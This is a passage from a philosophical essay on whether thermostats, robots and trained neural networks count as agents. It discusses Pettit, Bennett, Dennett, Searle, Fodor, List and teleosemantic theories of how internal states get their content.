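This shows convincingly that we don't need the intentional account of the thermostat. Bennett also claims that the account is false, but that claim rests largely on how we react to cases like the chameleon, which is weaker evidence. Pettit doesn't need that claim. If "agent" is meant to pick out systems whose goals and representations help explain their behavior, we have reason enough to exclude a system when the intentional account of it is redundant.

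Bennett's test also works better for Pettit's own robot than a requirement of variable realization does. Suppose the bottle-righting robot records the direction of the nearest bottle as a voltage in one wire, so that two volts always stands for "straight ahead". As in the thermostat, only one kind of state ever embodies that representation, so the robot would fail a strict requirement of variable realization. If we required only that some other component could have done the same job, the thermostat would pass too, because an engineer can replace its metal strip with an electronic sensor. Bennett avoids this dilemma because his condition applies to a whole range of behaviour instead of to each representation separately.

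The robot does not clearly pass even Bennett's test. It drives, grips and levers, which are different kinds of movement. But if a short formula could turn an object's size, shape, distance and direction into the right motor commands, the robot would look rather like the chameleon. Bennett treats passing as a matter of degree. A system whose goal-directed behaviour depends on thousands of different mechanisms passes easily, and for many systems between that and the chameleon, the intentional account is "permissible but not very good". The simplest version of Pettit's robot is probably one of these intermediate systems.

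Any learned policy is a single mathematical function from observations to actions, but that doesn't make it a single mechanism in Bennett's sense. A camera image consists of thousands of pixel values, and the images that make the tidying robot move towards a sock may have no short description in terms of those values.

### McCarthy and Dennett on thermostats

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to machines, including thermostats, provided we do it conservatively. His thermostat turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature and on one degree below it. McCarthy ascribes to it the goal that the room should be OK and only three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat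 is on.

McCarthy admits that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he is partly trying to provoke. But he thinks such a simple case makes it clearer what ascribing a belief involves. He later compared leaving out easy cases to starting the number system at two on the grounds that nobody needs to count one thing or none. He also does not think that complexity is what qualifies a system for beliefs. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, but it is hard to find any beliefs to ascribe to it.

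He illustrates how such talk can be useful with an example from his own house, where it was once too hot upstairs. The upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat might have mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a stuck valve was preventing a controller from turning off the hot water. This is a natural way to look for a fault, but a plumber could do the same job by asking which sensor was giving the wrong reading and which signal was having no effect, so the example doesn't show that the beliefs are indispensable.

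McCarthy's better argument concerns thermostats in general. A thermostat may contain a metal strip, a tube of mercury or an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs apply to all thermostats, so the beliefs are more constant across the class than the mechanisms. This shows variable realization across devices, but Pettit requires that a single device be able to realize the same belief in different ways.

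But many things with no beliefs can also be built in different ways. Dennett observes that there are indefinitely many ways of being a spark plug, and that nobody understands an engine without realising that various devices would fit the same socket. Spark plugs share a function, which we can state without mentioning beliefs. Thermostats likewise all measure the temperature and switch the heating at set points. McCarthy is right that this description is more general than one that mentions metal strips, but a more general description needn't be intentional.

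Dennett holds in *True Believers* that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there predicts only that it will stay put, which we already knew. A thermostat is one step up, though Dennett calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. Talk of a thermostat's beliefs and desires helps most people understand how it works, but an engineer doesn't need it.

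Yet for Dennett, whether something is an agent does not depend on how clever the observer is. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone dial. If they don't see that indefinitely many other finger movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. Jackson and Pettit use the flask to make a very similar point, that an exact physical account of one event can leave out what would have stayed the same if the details had been different.

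By this standard, the Martians would miss very little about a thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) argues that Dennett should have drawn this conclusion. He quotes Dennett's remark that confirming a very simple mechanical explanation of some behaviour disconfirms the fancy intentional one. Dennett therefore seems to rely on the unity condition in practice, and adopting it explicitly would give him a principled reason not to treat thermostats as intentional systems. Bennett adds that the condition does not favour animals over artefacts, because it concerns only the degree and kind of complexity in the patterns of a system's behaviour.

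### A thermostat with more sensors

Dennett would reply that the stopping place is arbitrary, and he supports this by improving the thermostat one step at a time. He starts with the simple device, whose states have little specific content. An engineer could connect the same control mechanism to a float in a water tank, or to a train's speedometer and throttle, and it would regulate the water level or the speed just as well. So we should say only that the thermostat believes some A is too F, without specifying A or F, rather than that it believes the room is too cold.

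Dennett then gives the thermostat more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can pick out people huddled together and shivering, and an ear, so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel for the boiler, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping round the doors. Each addition makes it harder to find any other job that the system could do without a change in its organisation. Eventually its states can be about hardly anything except heat and this particular room.

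Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents its world. In his view, we differ from thermostats in degree, but so greatly that understanding a thermostat tells us almost nothing about how people work inside.

He is surely right that the improvements are gradual, but it doesn't follow that the simplest thermostat is already on the scale. As Bennett says, even when something is a matter of degree, some things can "fall right off the bottom end". For example, one grain of sand isn't a very small heap, although we can make a heap by adding grains one at a time.

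We can see more clearly what does the work if we add sensors and nothing else. Suppose a thermostat has five thermometers around the room and turns on the boiler when at least three of them read below 66 degrees. Each thermometer reads either cold or not cold, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns. The number of patterns that turn on the boiler is

C(5,3) + C(5,4) + C(5,5) = 10 + 5 + 1 = 16,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. Any of these 16 patterns can embody "the room is cold". If all five read cold and one of them then breaks and reads warm, the boiler stays on. So the exact pattern doesn't make the difference, and the thermostat has variable realization of a sort.

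A thermostat with five thermometers is still not an agent. It registers cold exactly when at least three of them read below 66, and that condition is a single non-intentional state. All its inputs are also of the same sensory kind. Redundant parts make the machine more dependable, but a short mechanistic rule still describes how it works.

Suppose the five sensors are of different types: a thermometer, a camera that detects shivering, a microphone that picks up complaints, a detector of frost on the window, and a calendar set for the local latitude. Their inputs have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a cold room. By Bennett's standard, this thermostat is like the creature that makes one kind of movement in response to many different clues, so it meets the unity condition to some extent. The extent depends on how simply an engineer could describe what the sensors respond to.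 Five short rules would be enough if the camera responded only to one rhythm of movement and the microphone only to the word "cold", but no short list would do if the camera could tell shivering from dancing in all sorts of clothes and lighting. Dennett remarks that a general-purpose visual system would need vastly more complicated internal machinery than a detector of shivering objects.

Judged by variable realization alone, a thermostat with five good and very different sensors could reasonably be called an agent. Many people will find this hard to accept, because the thermostat only switches a boiler on and off.

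### Flexibility as a different ground

Pettit's more recent account better explains why a thermostat is not an agent. In 2023, he rules out the sunflower by requiring an agent to be flexible in the behaviour it uses to pursue its goal, not by appealing to variable realization.

A thermostat can regulate a room's temperature despite frost, draughts and crowds, but it detects all of these only as changes in temperature, and it always responds by switching the same boiler. If someone leaves a window open, the boiler burns more oil, and the thermostat can neither shut the window nor alert anyone to it. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps the circuit closed, even if there is an electric heater in the room. A thermostat with five different sensors can detect cold in more ways, but it can still only switch the boiler.

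This reason for excluding thermostats differs from the one Pettit gave in 2009 and is easier to apply. We can test a thermostat's flexibility by opening windows and breaking boilers, without first deciding what counts as a single mechanism or which level of description to use.

The flexibility requirement also achieves most of what variable realization was meant to achieve. A system that suits its means to its circumstances has to take in different information when different means are called for. Bennett points out that it would be magic if an animal always received the same simple stimulus and still found the right movement each time. So a system that is flexible in Pettit's sense will usually meet the unity condition too, unless a few parameters account for all its flexibility, as they may in the chameleon. But a system can meet the unity condition without being flexible, as the thermostat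 with five sensors shows. Dennett's fully improved thermostat meets both conditions, because it can change its fuel, its dealer or the weather stripping when one of them is the problem.

Other recent accounts exclude thermostats by requiring more than flexibility. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) require that a system's past actions change how it processes its inputs. A thermostat fails however many thresholds or types of information it uses, because its rule stays the same. This requirement would quickly settle the case of the five sensors. Their finer classification is less convincing. They put classical on/off thermostats in the lowest of three classes, among systems with no memory, but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, in the class above. Bennett's thermostat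 shows why on/off thermostats do not belong in the lowest class. At 68 degrees its heating may be on or off, depending on whether the temperature last reached 66 or 70, so its behaviour depends on its past.

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to work out the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably choose the action with the highest expected utility. They describe the thermostat as a standard example of a "simple reflex agent", the most basic type in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which acts on its immediate percepts by fixed rules. They chose their definition to capture human deliberation and accept that other fields may need a broader one.

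Both requirements are stricter than Pettit's, and they would probably exclude his robot as well as the thermostat. The robot can keep righting bottles without its program ever changing, and Pettit's description doesn't require it to compare possible actions.

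## Is behaving as an agent enough to be one?

If the tidying robot passes every test on Pettit's checklist, it is an agent, provided that agency requires nothing more. In his 2009 paper, Pettit considers three requirements that people might add: the right material, the right inner workings (an architecture like ours, or conscious experience), and the capacity to reason. He treats reasoning as a mark of persons, not of agents in general. Against the other two requirements, he argues that we ascribe agency to one another without assuming anything about people's material or inner processes.

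### What our ascriptions assume

Pettit is right that we can understand others as agents without knowing how they work inside. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, but he could still understand what other people wanted. Dennett (1971) similarly observed in *Intentional Systems* that a player who wants to avoid losing to a good chess computer does best to treat it as a rational opponent, and can do so without considering what it is made of, where it came from or whether it is conscious. But Dennett drew a weaker conclusion than Pettit's. He held that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer helps us predict it, and set aside whether it really has them.

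Our practice of recognising agents by their behaviour doesn't by itself show that behaving as an agent is enough to be one. People recognised water for thousands of years without assuming anything about its chemistry, and it still turned out to be H₂O. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a clear, drinkable liquid with a different composition, and many philosophers agree with him that this liquid would not be water. Agency might have a hidden nature too. Moreover, the people whose behaviour we explain in everyday life all have brains and, we assume, experiences. We have had little practice with anything that lacks them, so our habits are poor evidence of what we should say about such a case.

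A defender of Pettit can reply that the word "agent", like "clock" and unlike "water", applies to a thing because of what it does rather than what it is made of. If we open a clock and find a quartz crystal where we expected a spring, we don't conclude that it was never a clock. Similarly, if surgeons found silicon in a friend's head, I doubt that many of us would decide she had never wanted anything.

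But if we discovered that all her remarks had come from a look-up tree like Block's, we would have good reason to reconsider. So we do assume that some process inside her registers her situation and works out what to do, and Pettit's own conditions include this. His reply therefore works against anyone who insists on neurons without a further reason, but it can't by itself defeat an argument that registering a situation requires consciousness or a particular architecture.

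### Consciousness

In his best-known argument, from 1980, John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the book and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

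Pettit's robot, unlike the man in Searle's Chinese room, is in contact with the things its states are supposed to be about. Searle anticipated this difference, and asks us to suppose that some of the incoming shapes come from a camera and some of the outgoing ones move a robot's arms. The man still only matches shapes, and has no idea that he is moving anything. Searle is right about the man, but the candidate for agency is the whole robot. We can infer little about what the whole registers from the ignorance of one component, since no single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book, and so contain the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. People who think that understanding belongs to the system are usually unpersuaded, since they never claimed that the man would be aware of it.

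Searle's later argument bears more directly on representation. A thirsty woman who has never heard of hydrogen wants water, but doesn't want it under the description "H₂O". Her walk to the tap fits both descriptions equally well. Searle argues that only her conscious point of view determines that she wants it as water, since nothing in her behaviour, or in her neurons described from outside, does so. On his view, unconscious beliefs count as beliefs because they could become conscious, but a robot that could never be conscious has no point of view to determine how it represents a bottle.

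*Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem* (Anderson 2012) makes this kind of worry concrete with Robby, an imagined robot that has the right functional organisation but no experiences. Robby mines a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. When the market for C1 collapses, Robby's owner sends it to a second planet, where the conditions happen to distort its sensors in a useful way. Robby now reports 4 kilograms of C1 between 0.5 and 0.75 metres down only when there are 40 pounds of C2, a valuable solvent, between 50 and 75 feet down. The owner fits one cheap module that corrects Robby's sentences on their way to its voice box, and another that reverses the correction for sentences coming in from its microphones. Robby then mines C2 and speaks accurately about it, while its central system still produces sentences about C1.

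If the modules are parts of Robby, it seems to have true beliefs about C2. If they are external devices, it has false beliefs about C1 and the modules hide the mistake. Anderson thinks any choice between the two would be arbitrary. He then imagines kidnapping his neighbour Sally and taking her to a planet where her senses malfunction, so that she believes she is at home growing flowers when she is really mining C2. Two translation devices in her brain make her words fit her work. It would be offensive to say that these devices had repaired her beliefs. Anderson concludes that a system must be an object of moral concern before it can have genuine beliefs. On the utilitarian assumptions he starts from, being an object of moral concern requires conscious states such as pleasure and pain.

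Consciousness may not be the reason the two cases feel different. Sally has years of memories of flowers. She expects scent, petals and greenfly, and these expectations support one another and don't fit a solvent. If Robby had an equally rich set of states about patients, doses and hospitals, it would be much less arbitrary to say that it was wrong about what it was digging up. If its states are too thin to decide between C1 and C2, we can say that what it represents is partly indeterminate, though it still locates a deposit and digs in the right place. It is also unclear whether consciousness would remove the indeterminacy. A thirsty woman on Putnam's planet could have exactly the same experiences as a thirsty woman here but want a different liquid.

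In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) treats agency and consciousness as separate. A system could in principle pursue goals and control its actions without experiencing anything, and a passive "experience machine" could have experiences without doing anything. The separation depends partly on his preference for "thin" definitions, which build in few assumptions, and he acknowledges that some philosophers think agency requires consciousness. Searle would reject these definitions. I think the thin notion of agency is better for examining machines, because researchers can investigate a robot's organisation but have no agreed way to check whether it has experiences. That doesn't refute Searle, however. If he is right, the bottle-righting robot still differs from a thermostat in the ways that interest Pettit, but we would need a word other than "agency" for the difference.

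### An inner language

Jerry Fodor's requirement concerns a system's internal architecture. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, and people constantly have thoughts that nobody has had before. Fodor explains both facts by a language of thought, an inner code whose symbols combine according to rules, as words do in a sentence. He also uses this code to explain how a physical brain can reason. The brain can pass from "it is raining and it is cold" to "it is cold" because of the form of the inner sentence rather than its meaning, much as a calculator adds by applying rules to digits. On this view, a belief is an inner sentence with the right role in producing behaviour.

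In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) calls Fodor's position "industrial-strength Realism". On this view, beliefs are real only if the pattern we dimly see in people's behaviour also appears, with less noise, among structures in the brain.

Fodor's argument is strong where thought does recombine in this way, and some recombination matters for Pettit's agents too. If a kitchen robot could register a cup by the kettle but needed a separate mechanism to register a cup by the sink, it would look like a store of ready-made responses. But maps have reusable parts, just as sentences do. A robot that can mark a cup anywhere on a map can represent both situations without an inner grammar.

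Dennett suspects that philosophers base their picture of belief on people who talk. A diner can want a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and it is hard to see how a creature without language could want anything so specific. Speech can also require more precision than our desires had, as in Dennett's example of a waiter who asks a customer ordering some baked beans how many he wants. Desires with exact wording are special cases, and a dog's desire for its dinner needn't resemble them.

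He also points out that a system can conform to a rule without containing it. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics because selection favoured wings that worked, though the bird contains no statement of those principles. Training could similarly produce a policy whose behaviour fits certain beliefs and goals without producing any sentences in the network. So failing to find a language of thought in a trained network does not show that it lacks representations. But Fodor can still fairly ask what explains the network's success with combinations it has never met, and saying that it was trained explains little.

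### Living systems

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, object at a different point. They accept that if minds are essentially processors of information, language models comfortably count as agents. They reject that starting point in favour of theories on which mind depends on a body and its activity. Using a definition that Barandiaran and other colleagues proposed in 2009, they require three things of an agent:

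1. **Individuality:** it produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
2. **Normativity:** the conditions it needs to continue existing determine what is good or bad for it.
3. **Interactional asymmetry:** it regulates its exchanges with the environment according to these norms, and so is the source of what it does.

Their model case is a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sugar. Its metabolism makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the surrounding water. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps this process going, and some other chemicals are bad because they would break it down, so nobody has to assign the bacterium a goal. By contrast, if Pettit's robot leaves a bottle lying on its side, nothing bad happens to the robot, and the fallen bottle is a failure only by a standard that an engineer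 set.

This is an attractive account of why anything matters to a living thing. The third condition also separates acting from merely benefiting. When a nurse gives a patient what he needs, for example, the nurse is the one acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros find that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. People maintain it, its processing leaves no trace in the trained model, and the error function that shaped it is external to its operation. It also responds to prompts instead of initiating action, although they concede that adding memory, planning and tools makes it more of a source of its own behaviour. Some of their evidence is specific to the chatbots of 2024. For example, they write that a language model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it. A software assistant that runs tests and tries another fix when they fail does detect failure during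 a task, though its developers and users supplied the standard.

Waiting for a prompt is weak evidence against agency. List compares a system on standby to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. He also imagines a drone that monitors a coastline for a long period and responds to threats nobody defined in advance.

The requirement of self-maintenance is harder to assess, because its defenders don't tie it to metabolism. They think a person's habits also form a network that sustains itself through activity and gives rise to norms beyond survival. For example, one defender struggles to write his lines correctly because he identifies himself as a philosopher. So a machine isn't disqualified merely because it isn't alive, but it would need patterns of activity that sustain themselves and that it could lose.

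Suppose engineers give the bottle-righting robot a charging point, spare grippers and a program for using them, so that it must maintain itself or break down within a week. It now comes somewhat closer to meeting the three conditions. But it still deals with bottles exactly as before, so "it drove over because it registered a fallen bottle" is no better an explanation than it was before the change. Self-maintenance has given the robot another goal and perhaps something to lose, but it doesn't make righting bottles an action if it wasn't one already.

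Barandiaran and Almendros head their discussion with the claim that language models are not "(autonomous) agents". The word "autonomous" matters because a system whose norms arise from its own continued existence has a kind of autonomy that Pettit's robot lacks. But Pettit doesn't require an agent's goals to arise this way. A corporation, for example, can pursue a purpose that its founders wrote into its charter.

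### The intentional stance

Searle, Fodor and the defenders of self-maintenance all want to distinguish real agents from things that merely behave like them. Dennett thinks that if the behaviour is rich enough, there is no further fact to look for.

Dennett starts from three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to its physical state, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if the beliefs were true. In chess,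 this often cuts a long list of legal moves to about half a dozen reasonable ones.

Dennett thinks that being reliably predictable in this way is "all there is" to being a true believer. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but on his view how well it would work is an objective matter, so his Martians, who see only particles, miss a real pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour. Some readers infer something more relativistic from Dennett, that whether a system is an agent depends on who is looking. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay for AI safety researchers, denies that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent.

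Dennett later made the idea of a real pattern more exact. For him, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, with stripes made by alternating ten black dots and ten white ones, and a few dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one dot, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so nine exceptions add only about 90 bits. The stripes are therefore real despite being imperfect, and Dennett thinks the same is true of beliefs.

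Two people may also find different patterns in the same data and both get rich betting on them, one using a simple pattern with many errors and the other a complicated pattern with fewer. Dennett accepts that two different sets of beliefs might describe a person about equally well. This mild realism suits Pettit better than it may seem to, because he too needs a pattern that exists whether or not anyone takes an interest in it.

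The intentional stance doesn't explain why its predictions succeed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in a comment on jbkjr's essay. If an agent is just a system that we can predict by taking the intentional stance, then the stance's past success with a system gives us no reason to expect success in unfamiliar conditions. jbkjr replies that we can require the predictions to hold in new conditions too, but agrees that this takes further assumptions about what is inside the system. Pettit makes such assumptions from the beginning. The kitchen robot will probably find a cup on a shelf where nobody has put one before, because the process that found the other cups doesn't depend on their being on the counter. Without some such fact about the robot's organisation, its past successes would give us no reason to expect it to find this cup.

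### List's argument from indispensability

List offers a more direct route from useful description to real property. In his earlier paper on groups and AI, he argues as follows:

1. We can't make sense of the behaviour of certain organised groups without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we can't explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, then we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.
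3. So we have a provisional justification for assuming that these groups really are agents.

He supports the second premise by analogy with gravity. Physicists can't explain some phenomena without gravity, and that is a good reason to think it is real. He bases the first premise on the practice of social scientists, who model firms as maximising profit and states as players in strategic games. That premise doesn't cover the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because we would gain nothing by treating them as one agent.

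One could object to the first premise that the beliefs and decisions of a firm's members already explain what the firm does. Dennett helps to show a weakness in the second premise, which is that a false assumption can be very hard to do without because the truth is too complicated to work with. Scientists often rely on descriptions they know are too simple. Economists, for example, get useful results by assuming that traders are perfectly rational and have perfect information, but nobody concludes that such traders exist. List allows for this with the word "provisional", but the argument then also needs evidence about how the system works.

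List's more recent paper applies the same approach to AI and takes a different position on Dennett. List quotes Dennett's statement that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system, but finds this too dependent on interpreters. He thinks that predicting a system successfully from the stance is evidence of agency rather than what constitutes it, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

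List thinks we have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents, because an account of their algorithms alone wouldn't capture what they can do. He leaves room for doubt about particular cases. A language model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which counts against stable beliefs. But a system trained only to predict text may develop belief-like states as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He follows Levinstein and Herrmann in treating this as largely an empirical question.

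He also appeals, less convincingly, to the demand for explainable AI. Users want to know why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, and an answer that cites what the car registered and aimed at would be easier to follow than a list of calculations. This is a reason to build cars for which such answers are true, but it isn't evidence that they are true of existing cars.

### When the program is fully known

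A computer program is a hard test of the first premise because we can know everything about how it works. Dennett imagines a chess-playing computer of perhaps 10¹³ cells inside the Game of Life. Anyone patient enough could predict every cell perfectly without mentioning chess. But someone who recognises the machine as a chess player can make a good guess at its next move by looking for the best one, instead of following every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps.

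"Indispensable" is too strict a condition if it means that no other method of prediction would work. Agency would then never be indispensable for predicting the system here, or any trained policy whose parameters we know, because we can run a copy on the same observations and see what it does. But a perfect simulation of a person's brain would also predict that person's behaviour, and the person would still be an agent.

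Nor can it mean merely that other explanations are too difficult for us. If it did, Davidson's objection to Bennett would apply to networks too, since a network could stop being an agent merely because researchers had found an easier way to explain it. List comes close to this view when he says that we may ascribe choice to an AI system so complex that non-intentional explanations are "practically infeasible". But he treats the stance only as evidence, so he can say that finding an easier explanation removes some evidence of agency without changing the network. This is better than defining agency by the stance, but it leaves open what agency is.

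His treatment of an ordinary chess computer shows where to look. He denies that we need to view it as choosing, because we could describe it by a rule that takes each position to the next one. Write s for the present position and f(s) for the position after the computer's move. We could list f(s) for every s, but the list would be astronomically long. The short way to state the rule is

f(s) = the position s′, among those that a legal move can reach from s, with the highest value V(s′),

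where V is the program's measure of how good a position is. List admits in a footnote that if we need V to state the rule, we may not have got rid of choice after all.

I think the footnote is closer to the truth than the main text, but a formula with a maximum in it isn't enough to make something an agent. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. We could write a formula for that too, but nothing in the lightning stores the layout of the garden or compares paths before the strike. The chess computer stores the position of the pieces and calculates scores for moves it doesn't make. If we altered the stored position of a rook, it would choose a move to suit the altered board.

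An engineer who finds these states in the program has found which parts of the machine serve as its representations and goals. She hasn't shown that we can do without them. Her task is harder with a learned network. Knowing every parameter, like knowing the state of every cell in the Game of Life, lets her calculate what the network will do next, but she still has to discover whether anything in it works like the stored board.

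## Whether training can give internal states their content

Suppose an engineer finds the pattern of activity in the tidying robot's network that steers it towards socks and sometimes towards a dark patch of shadow. She can't find out by measuring the pattern further whether the robot has mistaken the shadow for a sock or correctly registered a dark patch, because she already knows what triggers the pattern and what it does.

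Philosophers often illustrate this problem with frogs. A frog flicks out its tongue at a passing fly, and does the same if an experimenter throws a small black pellet past it. A state of its nervous system, R, triggers the flick. On the simplest theory of content, a state represents whatever regularly causes it. Pellets cause R just as flies do, so R represents flies-or-pellets, and a frog that flicks at a pellet has made no mistake. This theory leaves no room for error, because anything that regularly causes a state becomes part of what it represents.

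Pettit also needs an account of what determines a representation's content, because he distinguishes a robot that acts on a false representation from one that fumbles. A representation can be false only if something determines what it represents.

### Content from success

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on its function, and they take their standard of error from biology. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Pumping is their function because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping. A heart that doesn't pump is therefore defective, but a heart that beat silently would not be. The philosopher David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, likewise treats representations as states whose biological function is to guide behaviour that suits certain conditions. On his account, the states represent those conditions.

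Ruth Millikan set out a theory of this kind in 1984. According to Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), she looks at what the users of a representation, its "consumers", needed in order to succeed. When a honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, the dance determines how far and in what direction other bees fly. In Shea's example, two seconds of vertical waggling sends them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, this flight helped colonies survive when there was nectar at the end. So the dance means that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun, and it is false if there is none, whatever made the bee dance. By the same reasoning, R means that there is a fly within reach, so a laboratory frog that saw only pellets would be wrong every time.

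Not everyone in this camp agrees about the pellet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes Karen Neander's view of toads, which have states that fire in response to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured these states because they helped toads to hunt flies, but Neander holds that they represent small, dark, moving objects. On her view, a toad that responds to a flying pellet represents it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Fodor thought that biology could not settle what such states represent. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports his complaint that if all and only flies are small, dark flying things, then detecting flies and detecting small, dark flying things look like the same function.

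Shea replies that we should ask what explains the frog's success. Frogs got food by snapping at small black things because those things were flies, so R's correlation with flies explains the success more directly than its correlation with small black things does. He admits that this doesn't decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", but thinks that such a simple system has no more exact content. Egan objects in *Content is pragmatic* that Shea gets determinate content only by appealing to pragmatic considerations, which would make content depend partly on the theorist's purposes. Her objection is more of a problem for fine distinctions than for coarse ones. A pellet makes R false whether R means "fly" or "flying nutritious object", and Pettit's distinction between false representation and fumbling rarely requires more precision than that.

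### Content from learning

The tidying robot didn't inherit its network, whereas frogs inherit the mechanism behind R. Millikan's account still covers learned states, because it derives their functions from the function of the mechanism that produces them. If babies have a mechanism for learning to recognise people by their faces, and a baby uses it to learn her father's face, the new state has the function of tracking him. Shea points out that this works only if the learning mechanism has a specific function. People can learn a loon's song through a general ability to find patterns in sound, and the function of that ability doesn't determine whether the new state represents loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound.

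The same training algorithm can produce a chess player or a sock collector, so the content of a neural network's states can't come from the algorithm's function alone. It would have to come from what happened during training.

Fred Dretske's theory bases content on the course of learning itself. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates it with a bird that pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Dretske's conditions are that

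1. an internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment,
2. the system learns to produce a certain kind of behaviour when it is in that state, and
3. it learns this partly because of the correlation.

Some state of the bird's visual system indicated red pellets before the bird learned anything. Learning connected that state to pecking because pecking in response to it brought food. The state now represents red pellets, and the bird makes a mistake if a red bead triggers that state. Dretske also counts the pecking as an action, because what the state indicates helps explain why the state causes pecking.

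Shea builds on Dretske but accepts more sources of content. His main notion is a task function, an outcome that the system produces in response to different inputs and across a range of relevant conditions. In addition, either natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to an organism's survival must have stabilised the tendency to produce the outcome, or somebody must have designed the system to produce it. Internal states have content because their relations to the world explain how the system achieves such outcomes.

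He illustrates this with a simple vehicle on a straight track. One internal register, r, varies with the vehicle's position, and another holds a fixed number, t. The vehicle computes

δ = t − r

and sets the speed and direction of its wheels according to δ. To put in some numbers, if t is 8 and the vehicle is at position 3, then δ is 5 and the vehicle drives to the right until it reaches 8, where δ is 0. Suppose that t used to change at random until the vehicle happened to find a charging point at 8, and that recharging fixed t at that value. Reaching 8 is now a task function that came from learning, and r represents the vehicle's position because its correlation with position explains how the vehicle gets there. If a fault makes r read 2 too high, the vehicle stops at 6 and its battery runs down. It fails because r misrepresents where it is.

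Shea offers this as a theory of simple states, like those that guide a reaching arm, and leaves open whether people's beliefs and desires need a different theory. In his 2009 paper, Pettit describes teleosemantics as more restrictive than his own approach but doesn't decide whether it is right. If teleosemantics is right, a system could behave as an agent would in every situation and still have no representations, because it had the wrong history.

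### An argument that training is enough

These theories suggest an argument that trained networks have representations:

1. If learning keeps a state in a system because of the state's effects, the state acquires the function of producing those effects.
2. Reinforcement learning keeps states in a network because their effects lead to reward.
3. A state whose function is to guide behaviour that suits a certain condition represents that condition.
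4. So a network trained by reinforcement learning has states with content of their own.

A state has content of its own if what it represents does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The word "milk" on a shopping list has no content of its own, because it refers to milk only through the people who use it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) defends much of this view. It holds that functions can arise through learning, design and stabilisation as well as evolution, as long as internal states reliably guide successful behaviour.

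Step 1 would be false if it covered every process in which something persists because of its effects, not just learning. A leaking gas hose may keep leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to mend it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Shea therefore lists the processes that confer functions, including learning from feedback. He argues that in nature these processes tend to go together with robust success and internal states that track the surroundings, so we can predict a great deal about a system once we recognise the combination.

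Training doesn't give every state in a network a function. If a unit has no effect on the robot's movements, changing its weights makes no difference to the reward, so its weights may stay close to their starting values. Other states may be by-products, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps. To show that a pattern she found has a function, the engineer has to show that it persisted because of what it did.

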